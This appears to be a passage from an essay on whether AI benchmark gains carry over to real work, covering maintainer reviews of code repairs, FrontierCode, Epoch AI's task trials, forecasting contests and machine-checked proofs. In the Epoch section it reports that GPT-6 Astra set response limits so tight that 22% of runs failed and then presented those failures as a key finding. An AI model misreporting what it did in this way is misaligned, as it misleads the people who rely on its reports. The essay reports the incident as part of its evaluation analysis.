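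Zhang and colleagues have better evidence from a test that developers couldn't have prepared for. They measured how well models released before 2025 predicted text written in 2025, including encyclopedia articles and summaries of scientific papers. For models without instruction tuning, the ranking on this test agreed well with the benchmark rankings after equal fine-tuning (average τ of 0.78). These models therefore seem to share a real general ability, though size probably explains much of it here too. For instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what most people use, τ was only 0.51. But instruction tuning changes how well a model predicts ordinary text, so the lower figure doesn't show that their common factor is preparation.

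For current commercial models, Epoch AI suggests building an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether models' scores on it follow the common factor. If they do, the factor probably reflects more than practice. But outsiders don't know what would be unusual for a given model, because they don't know what it trained on. Developers could help by recording, before they see the new benchmark, which kinds of task their models have practiced.

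## Checking gains against work done outside benchmarks

No model can have memorized an answer that nobody knows yet, such as the proof of an open conjecture or the result of a future election. The value of finding such an answer also doesn't depend on a benchmark's format, so practice helps only if it makes the model better at the work itself. This makes new work the strongest test of whether gains transfer beyond benchmarks. The work still needs a judge, though, and different judges can miss different flaws.

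### Judgment by the people who use the work

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 repairs by five models. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each repair. About 90% of the repairs had passed the benchmark's tests. All were for old tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so the study checked the benchmark's grading rather than how models perform on new tasks.

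The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore counts 68% as full marks, so a model whose repairs the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. On this scale, acceptance was 24 points lower than the test pass rate on average. Roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. Some didn't fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but didn't meet the project's standards.

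The baseline is uncertain because it is based on 47 repairs, but this uncertainty can't explain the gap. The models passed the tests about 56% of the time, and the maintainers accepted about 21% of all attempts before the adjustment. Even if the true baseline were 55%, the gap would be about 18 points.

A gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate doesn't show whether the *gains* were real. The pass rate in this sample rose from 32% for the oldest model (mid-2024) to 66% for the newest (September 2025), or about 28 points a year. Adjusted acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly, so the models improved about two-thirds as fast by the maintainers' standard. That estimate is shaky because the difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, and it shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, if we count only models that led the benchmark when they came out. The models also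 had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after review.

The coding company Cognition has tried to build the maintainers' standard into an automatic score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks and grading criteria written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects. Some criteria are *blockers*, meaning a maintainer would not merge a change that fails one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

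Tests check whether the code works, and other programs check whether the agent changed more than necessary. The agent must also write tests that fail on the original code. If a correct solution uses an unexpected function name, a language model adapts the tests to fit it. Another language model grades readability and design. Each task's author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, to find weaknesses in the grading.

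Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and the criteria stricter. These are the scores of six models on both versions, in percent:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
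| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |

SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third place to last. Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, which other companies made, lost nearly as much, so the drop is not good evidence that Cognition tuned SWE-2 to the old version. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) suggests another explanation. Cognition made SWE-2 by further training the open model Kimi K3, which raised its FrontierCode 1.1 score by 5.8 points, from 44.2% to 50.0%. The training raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4, a difficult test of command-line work, by the same amount, from 21.5% to 27.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4, although it was less than a point ahead of SWE-2 on FrontierCode 1.1. SWE-2 may therefore have inherited a weakness on harder tasks from Kimi K3. Running Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 2.0 would help settle this. A score of about 24% would mean that the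 gain from Cognition's training had not carried over.

FrontierCode is still a benchmark, and its graders only predict what a maintainer would decide. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which limits contamination but makes the grading hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels version 1.1 of the benchmark "Not enough info".

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, from October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. The models had about the same background information as a new employee and got one attempt per task, with no human help.

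*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the share of the criteria for a human employee's work that AI models met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In one experiment, Astra limited the length of the tested models' responses so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and a reader who saw only the finished report might have believed it.

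The researchers dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is good evidence of a useful capability, but the average no longer includes it. If the researchers keep dropping tasks that models can do, the average could stay flat while models take over more of the work.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard for employees. This doesn't show that the two leading models' index scores are inflated, because a model can be better than every other model and still fall short of an employee. We would have to compare the two with their predecessors on the same tasks to find out whether their gains on the index carried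 over to real work. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, as in October, only a large difference would be clear. If the change varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average change would have a standard error of about 6 points.

The Remote Labor Index has human evaluators compare AI work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. The newer models also ran with better agent software, so the increase isn't all due to the models. Running an older model with the new software would show how much each contributed. Brand and Burnham expect progress on this index to correlate with real usefulness, but warn that even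 high scores wouldn't mean AI could do whole jobs.

### Judgment by later events

Whether a forecast comes true doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how well it was written. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson treats as a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year earlier.

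Metaculus usually compares two forecasters with the formula

score = 100 · ln(p / q)

where p and q are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If the points here follow that rule, a lead of 20 is like giving the actual outcome a 61% chance when the other side gave it 50%. A lead of 0.26 is like 50.1% against 50%.

Exaggerating lowers a forecaster's expected score under this rule. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance but says 90%. The forecaster gains 25 points if the event happens and loses 110 if it doesn't, for an expected loss of about 15 points.

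Question sets vary in difficulty, but the professionals answer the same questions as the bots, so their scores serve as a control. The shrinking gap is therefore good evidence that the bots became better forecasters. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models, because a bot also includes software that searches for news and combines forecasts. Bots might also copy the odds from prediction markets, which would improve their forecasts without improving their judgment. And if Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on these same questions, some of their success was luck.

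In September 2026, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). No AI had won it before. But a win is weaker evidence than a team's average, because luck helps decide who comes first among many entrants. An entrant who cares only about winning may also do best by making forecasts more extreme than their real beliefs.

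### Judgment by proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

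A proof checker gives much stronger evidence than a test suite. Before the proof, computers had confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of individual cases without settling it. The proof checker Lean confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so the result holds for every case. It rejects an argument that is fluent but wrong.

People still have to check that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s). It says that whenever ζ(s) = 0, either s is a negative even integer or its real part is ½. The simplest formula for ζ(s) is the infinite sum

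1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

but this converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1. Lean's mathematics library gives a sum that doesn't converge the value zero. If someone used this formula as the definition everywhere, the formal statement would be about a different function. A statement can also become too easy. If its assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them.

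Checking the statement means reading it and the definitions it uses, not 17 million lines of proof. Many mathematicians can do this for a famous conjecture. An obscure problem takes more care, especially when the model that proved the result also wrote the only formal version of the problem.

A proof checker also doesn't show who did the work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore decisive evidence of what Claude and an expert can do together, but it doesn't establish whether Claude would have found it alone.

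### Successes and success rates

If a developer has a model attempt thousands of problems and publishes only the proofs that pass checking, the published theorems still hold. This is like best-of-n sampling with a judge that never overrates a wrong proof. But the selection hides the failures. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving each of 4,000 open problems would solve at least one 98% of the time, and its developer could announce a famous result.

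On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The resulting rate of about 9% includes partial progress and depends on which problems OpenAI chose.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts over a sign error a day after releasing them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean catches this kind of mistake if the formal proof covers the affected step. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Readers have to work through the rest to find errors, so more than three papers may be flawed. Still, three withdrawals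 out of 722 hardly change the conclusion that the model produced a great deal of new mathematics.

The success rate is clearer in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3. If we treat the problems as a random sample of their kind, the true success rate is probably between 90% and nearly 100%.

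Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. It was right to correct those errors, but checking only the disagreements can raise a score and never lower it. If Astra and an expert made the same mistake, the answer would still count as correct. Such shared mistakes are probably rare in long calculations.

The problems in *TheoPhysEval* were well defined, and models have done much worse when they had to come up with the idea themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test is demanding because the agents had to produce a measurable improvement, but it covers only one discovery, so it doesn't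 give a general success rate either.

### From new work back to a benchmark score

No earlier model could do the new mathematics and physics, so this work shows large, real gains in capability. It doesn't show how much of the rise on any particular benchmark was real, because a model that memorized half the problems it newly solves on a mathematics benchmark might still prove a new theorem.

When a model fails at new work, it is just as hard to tell whether its gain in score was genuine. A coding model may have become much better at fixing bugs and still write changes that no maintainer would merge, because it started even further below that standard.

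Evaluators need to have the more trusted judge assess the gain itself. In the invented transfer table, 96 of the coding model's repairs to new issues passed only after training. Maintainers could review those 96 mixed with a sample of the base model's passing repairs, without being told which are which. If they accept 60% of the base model's repairs and 55% of the newly passing ones, the new passes are nearly as reliable a sign of a good repair as the base model's. If they accept only 10% of the newly passing repairs, most of the gain is probably gaming, unless those issues are much harder to fix well. The maintainers can check whether they are harder by writing their own repairs for a few of them and having colleagues review those repairs in the same way.
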